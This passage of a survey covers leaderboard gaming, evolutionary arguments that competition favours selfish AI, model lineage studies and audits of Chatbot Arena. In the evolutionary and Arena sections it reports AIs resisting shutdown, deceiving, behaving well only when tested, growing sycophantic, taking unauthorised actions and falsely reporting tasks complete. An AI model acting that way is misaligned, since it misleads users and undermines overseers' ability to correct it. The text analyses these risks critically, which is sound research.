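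A score from one task is very noisy. Averaging k tasks cuts the variance to about σ²/k, but it also shows the developer k tasks in every round. If there are F tasks in all, Truong and colleagues prove that the loss after t rounds is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+F}$$

The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds no information once kt reaches a third of F. With 400 tasks, that happens in the fifth round if the evaluator uses 32 tasks per round, and in the 134th if it uses one.

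The evaluator can offset this leakage by correcting the test, using incident reports and audits to find neglected areas and adding more tasks from them. What the developer learned in earlier rounds then goes out of date. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator who knew about only four of the eight skills that mattered. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and grew faster with more tasks per round, but with correction it rose and then fell. An evaluator who corrects quickly can reveal more tasks. Revealing many tasks and updating slowly gave the worst results, and many benchmarks do roughly that by default. Quick correction is hard in practice. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

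Keeping a test secret also creates problems. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend hiding a test's questions but publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the SAT, the American college admissions test, does. But a student can memorise only a few questions, whereas an evaluator testing a closed model has to send every question to the model's developer, which can keep a copy. Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a hidden test. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also supplies training data to developers, and any overlap between the two could favour its clients. Adding new questions is not enough to prevent tuning either. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new ones from its users, but its scoring rule is public, so a developer can still train for what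 wins votes.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Chen and colleagues' game is unstable because the reward jumps when one model overtakes another. On an arena, going from one point behind a rival to one point ahead raises the expected win rate against it only from 49.9% to 50.1%. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) made the reward depend on win rate instead and found that a pure equilibrium does exist if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

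It therefore matters whether the market rewards rank itself or quality near the top. Raman and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Models within 150 arena points of the leader handled 70% of the text, and usage spread across more developers between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers there, at least, don't all choose the top-ranked model. Journalists and investors may care more about first place, so the endless overtaking probably describes competition for publicity better than competition for sales. Where rank is rewarded, the temptation to tune to the rankings has grown, because the gap between the arena's leader and its tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026.

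The assumption that developers know each other's quality is also doubtful, since companies keep unreleased models secret. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) analyse a contest in which each player knows only their own ability and luck affects the results. A little more effort then slightly improves the odds of winning instead of flipping the ranking, and a pure equilibrium exists. But competition still pushes weaker players to put too much effort into routine work, such as brute-force tuning, that raises scores without special expertise. Benchmaxxing can therefore occur even when a pure equilibrium exists.

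Qiu and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about large prizes. In Qiu and colleagues' contest, players can also put in creative effort, which is useful, and top-heavy rewards increase it. In Chen and colleagues' game, all effort is useless, and a large gap in reward only makes overtaking more tempting. Which result applies to AI companies depends on how much of what they do to climb a leaderboard also improves the model. Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to Kaggle machine-learning competitions before ChatGPT's release. Stronger contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones and a similar amount of routine effort. This fits the theory, but it can't show how much routine effort the weaker contestants would have put in without rivals.

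Treating quality as a single number has some support. After the shared training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, though most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. But on the arena, Raman and colleagues found that some models had lasting strengths in particular areas. Cohere's, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall level would suggest. Chen and colleagues' game-theory model can combine several abilities into one weighted number, but "quality" then means quality as that benchmark weights it. A ranking that is correct by those weights may still be wrong for a user with different needs.

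Finally, the game is played once, while real developers compete again at every release. In theory, repeated play can sustain restraint if each side can see when the other breaks it and respond. But benchmark-specific training is hard to detect, so this seems unlikely to help much. The effects of tuning also last longer than the game allows. A company that has built training data for a benchmark can reuse it in its next model with little extra work, so the leader may never cut back. Both developers would then keep the tuning they have already done, and each new round of overtaking would start from a higher score.

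## Whether evolution is the right model for competition among AI systems

Game theory explains competition for leaderboard rank by each developer's decisions. An evolutionary explanation is about which traits spread among models, whether or not anyone wants them to. Some researchers expect competition to produce AI systems that protect their own interests in ways that harm people. Others compare developers to dog breeders, who mostly get the traits they want.

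### The case that competition favours selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 formulation of the three requirements for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal survival. Any population that meets all three evolves by natural selection, even if it isn't alive. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

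AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness, so they meet all three conditions for natural selection. Even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and training methods that worked before. Hendrycks thinks the open question is how strong the selection is, and he expects it to be strong if AIs change quickly, differ widely and compete hard.

Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does merely seeming useful. AIs that are harder to switch off will tend to last longer. Hendrycks also imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The agents told only not to get caught have more options, so they tend to do better and spread.

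Hendrycks calls AI agents selfish when they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. Like parasites, they can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. He argues that natural selection usually produces selfishness, and that competition will weaken safety measures enough for natural selection to dominate AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will be selfish even if some developers build good ones.

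The word "selfish" has a broad meaning here. In an appendix, Hendrycks grants that an agent can sometimes spread its information best by giving up power or by sacrificing itself for others like it. So even strong selection would not by itself be a reason to expect power-seeking or self-preservation. The historical evidence is also indirect. Hendrycks notes that AI has moved from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but that isn't an example of selfishness spreading.

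In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare the inner loop, training, to an organism growing up. They compare the outer loop, along with the choices of customers and regulators, to evolution. They consider training the most obvious pressure on today's models, but think the evolutionary kind could matter more in future.

They also separate selection from competition, since rivals can compete without either of them changing. They see one danger in selecting agents for outperforming other agents, because harming a rival then helps an agent as much as improving does, which could favour spite, aggression or deception. Arena rankings are relative in this way, but two models on an arena never interact, so neither can harm the other. Spite would need agents that interact, for example by trading or negotiating.

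Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents running on Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini played a repeated game that set each player's interest against the group's. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. All three groups faced the same kind of selection, so the outcome depended heavily on each model's initial dispositions.

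### Selecting a trait and editing it

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here w is the number of direct descendants a model leaves, and Δz is how far those descendants differ from it on average. The first term, selection, is positive if models with more of the trait leave more descendants. The same kind of covariance raised flattery in the example with 27 variants. The second term covers changes between parent and child. In wild animals those changes are mostly random and tend to average out, but AI developers change models on purpose, so the second term can be large and can cancel the first.

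The equation is true of any population, so it can't show that selfishness will spread. Whether it does depends on the size and sign of the two terms, and critics of Hendrycks argue that developers control both terms.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions easy to meet. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places populations on a range from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. In a clear case, small random changes build up as parents pass them to offspring. AI engineers make large changes deliberately, can partly predict the effects, and borrow ideas from rival companies. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. As an essay from Human Progress notes, most dog breeds are friendly because breeders selected ruthlessly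 against aggression.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. Deliberate selection can work for a single developer with no rivals, he argues, but under competition, a developer who selects against selfishness may end up with a less successful product than a rival who doesn't. He adds that training can't remove every form of deception from an AI that understands its situation. Three scientists who warn about "evolvable AI" raise a related concern that developers will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour alone. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

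The reply works for traits that a breeder can see. A dog that bites will eventually do it in front of its owner, but a developer can't select against bad behaviour in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Breeding can also have bad side effects. For example, breeding pugs for flat faces left them struggling to breathe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that selecting AI for usefulness will similarly make it submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. If so, breeding makes a takeover less likely than Hendrycks suggests, but it gives no reason to expect models to be honest.

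There may also be too few developers and generations for evolution to have much effect. Only a handful of companies build the strongest models, and Boudry suggests that an instinct for self-preservation could take millions of rounds of selection to emerge. Hendrycks predicts that there will be many different AIs, because armies, companies and individuals will each want their own, and that a generation could eventually take minutes. Even if he is wrong, a few rounds are enough to strengthen a tendency that already varies among the candidates, as the breeder's equation shows. Models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deceit and vengefulness, so selection would not have to create those patterns from nothing.

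Boudry argues that a model that has picked up deceptive patterns only appears to deceive. On this view, a moth's false markings help its genes spread, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This seems right about a single running copy but too strong about versions of a model. In an A/B test, developers are more likely to build the next version from one that misleads users into rating it highly, so the habit can spread even if the model has no desires.

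Developers can also remove a trait directly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Boudry and Friederich add that when companies copy improvements from one another, lines of descent mix and natural selection has less effect. But Hendrycks counts imitation as inheritance, and it can spread bad habits as easily as good ones. His example is companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos. Removing a trait also requires a developer to notice it and want it gone. Boudry concedes that AI engineers may increasingly select for behaviour they like without understanding what produces it.

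Customers are another possible check. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits, because people can select for obedience and docility, and they draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. Hendrycks agrees that companies have some commercial reasons to make models safer but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. Neither side offers a measurement that would settle the question. Much may depend on whether buyers notice failures. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a user who gets a confident wrong answer may never find out it was wrong, so the market probably punishes visible failures much more than hidden ones.

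Both sides think AIs could be gravely dangerous if they went "feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Instrumental convergence is another reason AIs might seek power, and it doesn't depend on evolution. The argument is that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI may seek them whatever its goal is. Boudry and Friederich don't discuss it in their paper, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says that it rests on contested assumptions.

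### Family trees of nearly two million models

Developers use the website Hugging Face to share models that others can download and modify. A developer who fine-tunes a model, training it further for some purpose, can tag the result with the name of its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to build family trees from the public records of the site's 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Some lineages reach nearly 40 generations, though many trees are broad and shallow.

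Laufer and colleagues compared related models by treating the text of each model's record as if it were DNA. The text includes the model's licence, languages and task, and they measured how much the terms in two records overlapped. As expected, models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But siblings, which are models adapted from the same parent, were more alike on average than parent and child. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each child would drift away from the parent in its own direction. It seems that developers tend to change their starting models in similar ways.

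Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child links. They usually moved from restrictive or commercial terms, such as those of Google's Gemma, to looser ones, sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence. Models that listed many languages had children that listed few, most often English. Documentation shrank to about half its length. In about 30% of derived models, it contained a phrase indicating that software had written it. The task changed in 23% of links, also mostly in one direction.

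Averaging a change over all parent–child links gives the second term of the Price equation. These trends therefore describe what developers do when they make a new version, and could occur even if every model left the same number of descendants. Laufer and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers are responding to pressures such as demand for English-language products. Such pressure acts on people as they edit, which is closer to Boudry and Friederich's picture than to blind selection. Some of the similarity between siblings may come from software that fills in the records automatically.

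The study can't show whether models become more flattering or deceptive over generations, because the records don't describe behaviour. It also leaves out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and any family link that a developer didn't report.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared behaviour directly by giving 305 models the same 600 prompts and converting each model's answers into a short list of numbers that reflects their meaning. Using these lists, a classifier distinguished related pairs of models from unrelated ones with 92–93% accuracy, although each test used only a few dozen pairs. Wu and colleagues also trained a Llama model further on mathematics problems. Ten examples moved it a distance of 0.69 from the original, and 10,000 moved it only to 0.80. Most of the original pattern remained, so derived models seem to inherit much of their parent's behaviour.

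Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that nobody verifies the parentage tags on Hugging Face. Their method for inferring parentage uses the fact that a model assigns a higher probability to a text after training on it, and its descendants keep some of the increase. In 25 small trees they built, the method found the right parent for 74% of models when given the actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. They also cite evidence that hostile prompts optimised against a base model work better on its descendants than prompts optimised against unrelated models. A weakness can therefore pass from a model to its descendants without anyone selecting for it.

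These studies support the claim that open models meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't measure whether deceptive or self-preserving models leave more descendants than other models, which Hendrycks' conclusion depends on. Researchers could find out by running behavioural tests across a large family tree of models and counting each model's descendants.

### Ideas that selection may discard

Selection tends to reduce the variety it acts on. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about this in AI research, where ideas and methods compete. They draw on exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function later becomes important for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. People can find a second use for an idea only if it has been preserved until then. If researchers must show benchmark gains to get published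 and funded, some ideas will disappear before anyone finds that use.

Lotfi and colleagues rely mainly on historical cases. Engineers developed graphics processors to draw images quickly, and these chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images, became the core of many image generators. In the late 1990s the field moved away from neural networks because another method, the support vector machine, looked better on the benchmarks of the time. As a result, the LSTM, a network for processing sequences that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, attracted little attention for years before it powered voice assistants.

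All these ideas survived, so we can't use them to estimate how many others were lost. Some also had support that didn't depend on AI benchmarks, such as demand for graphics chips from people who wanted better graphics. And a benchmark, ImageNet, brought neural networks back into favor. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks drew on ideas that earlier exploration had produced. They concede that nobody can observe the lost ideas, and compare the case for keeping variety to the case for protecting species whose future value is unknown.

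Lotfi and colleagues also cite some statistical evidence. A 2020 analysis by Klinger and colleagues of about 110,000 AI papers found that the range of topics had stopped growing and that work involving private companies tended to be less diverse. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs and agreement on methods that work may also have narrowed the field. They also cite a study of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools increase scientists' output while narrowing the topics they study. Because that study is about the use of AI tools, it provides little evidence about benchmarks.

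Their argument is more persuasive for research on safety than for research on capabilities. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, and decades of use have shown that scores on such tasks track real progress. Researchers haven't agreed on what makes a model aligned or interpretable, and their tests for these properties have no comparable record. Selecting strongly for high scores on an early safety test could eliminate the research needed to develop a better measure.

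Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add other ways for research to get published and funded. A conference could rank papers once for novelty and once for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. Reviewers could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and funders could support unusual projects for a fixed period. Lotfi and colleagues say that if they are wrong, the only harm is some inefficiency. That loss could still be considerable, since money for speculative projects may come from safety work that already shows results.

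## Audits of Chatbot Arena, the public voting leaderboard

Developers usually choose among their model variants in private. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because companies test unreleased models there under codenames, on a site anyone can visit. In 2025 Singh and colleagues used this to audit the arena. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The arena's organisers leave private tests out of the data they publish, so the researchers also ran a script on the site from January to March 2025. It collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each anonymous model to identify itself.

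Eight of the audit's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the arena. The audit grew out of a complaint that Cohere staff sent to the organisers in November 2024, after noticing that their Aya Expanse model appeared in few comparisons. Competing on the arena gave the team data that most academics lack, but also a motive to find fault. Anyone can check many of the audit's counts against public records, but not its counts of private tests.

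### Private tests under codenames

The script found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. In the conference version of the paper, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and say only that one developer tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about themselves. Several private models belonging to the arena's organisers answered that they were ChatGPT, and 14 others gave no usable answer. The dates are also uncertain. The paper places all 27 of Meta's variants in March, but its own log lists two of them, "frost" and "anonymous-engine-2", in February.

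Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few favoured companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. The organisers, who had by then renamed the site LMArena, reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They say any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself ran nine private tests in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before and entered variants then as part of the audit, which weakens the comparison. The organisers also promise that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy did not, and some developers may not have known they were allowed to.

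### How much private testing adds to a score

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests up to 50 variants and publishes only the best. The second version of their paper is inconsistent about how much this raises the published score. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

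In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers had already objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of applying the arena's rating formula to votes, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. Both objections seem right about the original. The second version fits the Bradley–Terry model to simulated votes, but the spread is still an assumption. The 50-point and 100-point figures are both simulation results, not measurements from the arena.

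The researchers also ran a live test in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the organisers they were identical. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had been finalists for release.

| Pair of entries | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
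| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

LMArena complained that the paper omitted the error bars, which its second version includes, and correctly argued that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. If the bars are 95% intervals, luck alone would separate two identical models by at least that much about one time in four. The other pair's bars also overlap, but luck would produce a 38-point gap only about three times in a hundred, so voters probably did rate those two model versions differently. That conclusion is less certain because the researchers presented this pair as the highest and lowest of the scores they obtained.

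A developer can raise its score by testing identical copies of a model and publishing the one that scores highest by chance. According to the paper's appendix, a score based on 3,000 votes has a random error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Publishing the best of 50 identical copies would add about 14 points, or 18 by the appendix's rougher formula. The organisers' own simulation, based on real arena data, gave about 11. The two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck, and the organisers are right that it is far smaller than 100 points, but "tiny" is too strong when 17 points can span four places in the ranking. With 1,000 votes, the standard deviation rises to 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22.

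The organisers add that fresh votes erase this gain, which is true in the long run but can take a while. If the old votes keep counting equally, a model with 3,000 votes from private testing still has 60% of its lucky gain after another 2,000 votes. Developers tend to advertise their rank at launch, when few fresh votes have come in, as xAI did with Grok 4.1.

Variants that really differ are a bigger issue. The appendix considers 50 variants whose true arena strength has a standard deviation of 20 points. By the best-of-N formula, the winner would score about 47 points above the average variant, with 43 points coming from real differences and 4 from luck. Fresh votes would remove only the 4 points that came from luck.

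The organisers think the 43 points are legitimate because helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". Whether they are right depends on why voters prefer the winning model. More accurate answers would benefit users everywhere, but if the answers are only better formatted, the gain is specific to the test.

The organisers' argument, even if it is right, supports private testing more than it supports keeping the scores private, because a developer could find its best variant just as easily if the arena published the results for all of them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the organisers' first replies did not address this point. He wanted a footnote on any top-ranked model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of the others. Readers could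 then distinguish a company whose variants all do well from one that found a single good variant among many mediocre ones.

### Who gets the questions and votes

A developer that serves its model to Chatbot Arena through its own connection receives every question users put to that model, as well as a score. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask the organisers for 20% of the data on their own models.

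Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restricted licences received 29.7% between them, and the 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at about 9% when it was actually 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly over what counts as open, since the paper's two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. OpenAI and Google together received 39.6%, slightly more than those 124 models combined.

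Part of the imbalance arose because the arena showed some models more often than others. On one day in January 2025, a Google model codenamed "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 comparisons that the script collected, or about 34%. No model from the Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than about 3% of a day's comparisons. These are single-day peaks in small samples, so they exaggerate the usual difference. The organisers say they show the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that large labs often have several of the best models.

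To test how useful arena data are for training, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of arena data. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
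| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise in the win rate as a "112%" gain. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The organisers correctly point out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a 112% gain there is not a 112% gain on the arena. ArenaHard is still relevant evidence, because the arena's team published it and its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those of human voters. That correlation may be weaker for models trained specifically on arena data.

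The MMLU result is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the gains are narrow, but can't establish it. A model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning new facts, and its score on a multiple-choice test would then hardly change. A test of open-ended questions from a different group of users would have been more informative.

Training specifically for arena questions would plausibly raise a model's ranking. Many questions recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The questions also reflect an unusual group of users. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A developer can also benefit without training on the questions, by using them to decide how much code, mathematics or Russian to include in its training data.

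The audit didn't establish what any developer did with its share. LMArena (2026) later announced that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations "to improve their models for production use cases and user preferences". So the arena's results do influence how companies build models, though nobody outside those companies knows how strongly.

### Models that quietly stopped appearing

In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten comparisons or fewer, but the arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently removed. That must be an overcount, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243, so some of the 205 were officially retired. If all 47 were among them, the arena had silently retired 158 models, still most of those it had ever ranked.

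The researchers also say that removals affect open models more than closed ones, though the difference is modest. About 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models had been removed, compared with 80% of closed models.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because the questions change over time. English fell from over 80% of the arena's questions in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A model that retired early keeps a score it earned mostly on English questions, while newer models get more questions in Russian and Chinese. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one just as the questions changed altered the order of the final ranking. The researchers designed the example to produce that result, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

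According to its current rules, Arena reweights votes so that how often it shows a model doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for a model appearing rarely, but it can't supply the votes a model stops receiving once Arena no longer shows it.

### What voters reward, and how the arena adjusts for it

Longer answers won most votes in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, and Willison says that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length do well on the arena. Surge AI, which competes with the arena's owner for AI labs' spending, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer with a wrong detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge concludes that an answer that looks competent will beat a correct one. But two people choosing at random would also disagree half the time, and when two models are close in quality, many votes depend on taste.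 An average over thousands of votes can still contain useful information.

The arena's adjustment for length and formatting is called style control. In simplified form, the adjusted formula is

$$\log_{10}\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{400} + \beta_1 x_{\text{length}} + \beta_2 x_{\text{format}}$$

Each x is the difference between the two answers in length or formatting, and each β is how much voters respond to that difference. The program estimates the βs and the models' scores together from the same votes. The two effects can be separated because a model's answers vary in length from one question to the next. If an answer twice as long as its rival wins 60% of the votes between equally strong models, doubling the length adds about 70 points, and a model that always writes at double length loses about that many when the adjustment is switched on.

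Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons partway through in March 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had already been answering them. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias.

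Correcting for the left-hand position is easy because position doesn't affect an answer's quality. But some long answers contain more useful material, so an adjustment for length may remove credit for real quality along with padding, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of each it has removed. The formula also corrects only for features that have their own terms. Flattery, a confident tone or a well-placed joke can still raise a score, so once length has little effect, a developer who wants votes has more reason to work on tone.

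### Fake votes

People can also vote dishonestly. Singh and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that attackers can cheaply work out which model wrote an answer and vote accordingly. They also cite Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) and Min and colleagues (2025), who suggest that voting strategies can inflate a model's rank.

A developer could raise its model's score with relatively few fake votes. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents would gain about 10 points from roughly 90 fake wins if the organisers failed to catch them. The arena limits votes per internet address, screens out bots and discards votes in conversations where a model reveals its identity. But it also tells developers their model's codename and when its test begins, which would make it easier for a dishonest developer to find its own model. The audit did not look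 for such cheating and offers no evidence that any developer has done it.

### Arena as a company

The site began as a project of several universities, and researchers at Berkeley later ran it. It is now a private company called Arena. According to *Arena*, a page by its investor Lightspeed, founders Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang are chief executive and chief technology officer, and the third founder, Ion Stoica, is chairman. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

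Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, so it publicly ranks some of its own customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from this service, launched in September 2025, passed $30 million that December and had reached $100 million by June 2026. The audit was published before the service began, so its evidence does not cover this arrangement, and nothing suggests that paying customers rank higher. Still, a company that depends on the labs for income has less reason to limit their private testing.

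Private testing continues. By the time the site had collected three million votes, it had run more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. The organisers have said that codenamed tests help companies "learn about what to release publicly", so the results can influence which models are released. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopt only one of the audit's five main recommendations.

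| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Arena sends the results privately to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased variant |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quota |
| Prioritise the comparisons that would most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for integrity and user experience |
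| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's adjustments to how often models appear have become harder to follow. The 30 April version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said that new and leading models might appear more often. The current version omits this.

Other rules have become stricter since early 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters, as the organisers acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison. A developer that wants a score before its model's full release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference. Scores from private tests count as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. In 2025 the organisers promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for developers who tested more than ten variants in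 parallel, but the current rules don't specify how many fresh votes are needed. They require at least 1,000 votes in total, which leaves considerable room for luck. They also don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried, so the leaderboard still lacks the footnote Willison asked for.

Arena has started to rank models by what happens when they carry out tasks, as well as by votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents based on signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes or express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive reports that a task is complete. If developers compete on that index, the competition could create pressure against deception, provided that Arena can detect it.

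Until 30 September, Arena scored how well an agent takes direction by checking whether it fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This could reward the wrong thing, because an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

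## Fixed tests: how far scores overstate ability

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, unlike an arena, where visitors ask new ones every day. The questions are usually public and often stay in use for years, so a model can score well for reasons that don't make it more useful for other tasks.

Contamination means that the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. A model can also gain from training on the test task, which means practising the kind of problem the test contains without seeing its questions. Test reuse means repeatedly choosing between model variants by their scores on the same questions, as in the example of the 27 candidates.

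| Cause of a high score | How to detect it | What happens on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Get the model to recite the test, or compare its scores on old and new questions | The gain disappears |
| Training on the test task | Give every model the same practice and see whether the gap closes | The gain remains, but may not carry over to other tasks |
| Test reuse | Score the chosen model once on questions that played no part in the choice | The lucky part disappears |

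Developers can search their own training data for the test questions, though a simple search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders rarely have the data, but *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that works without it. Many benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it was almost certainly trained on the file. The test requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't disclose, and it can miss questions that leaked one at a time.

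### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

Before language models, the main worry was test reuse, such as the years of tuning on ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

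Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained much of the difference. Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones by how often human checkers agreed with the label. With only a few checkers per photograph, chance made some photographs look clearer than they were, just as the best of 27 scores is partly luck. Correcting for this cut the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

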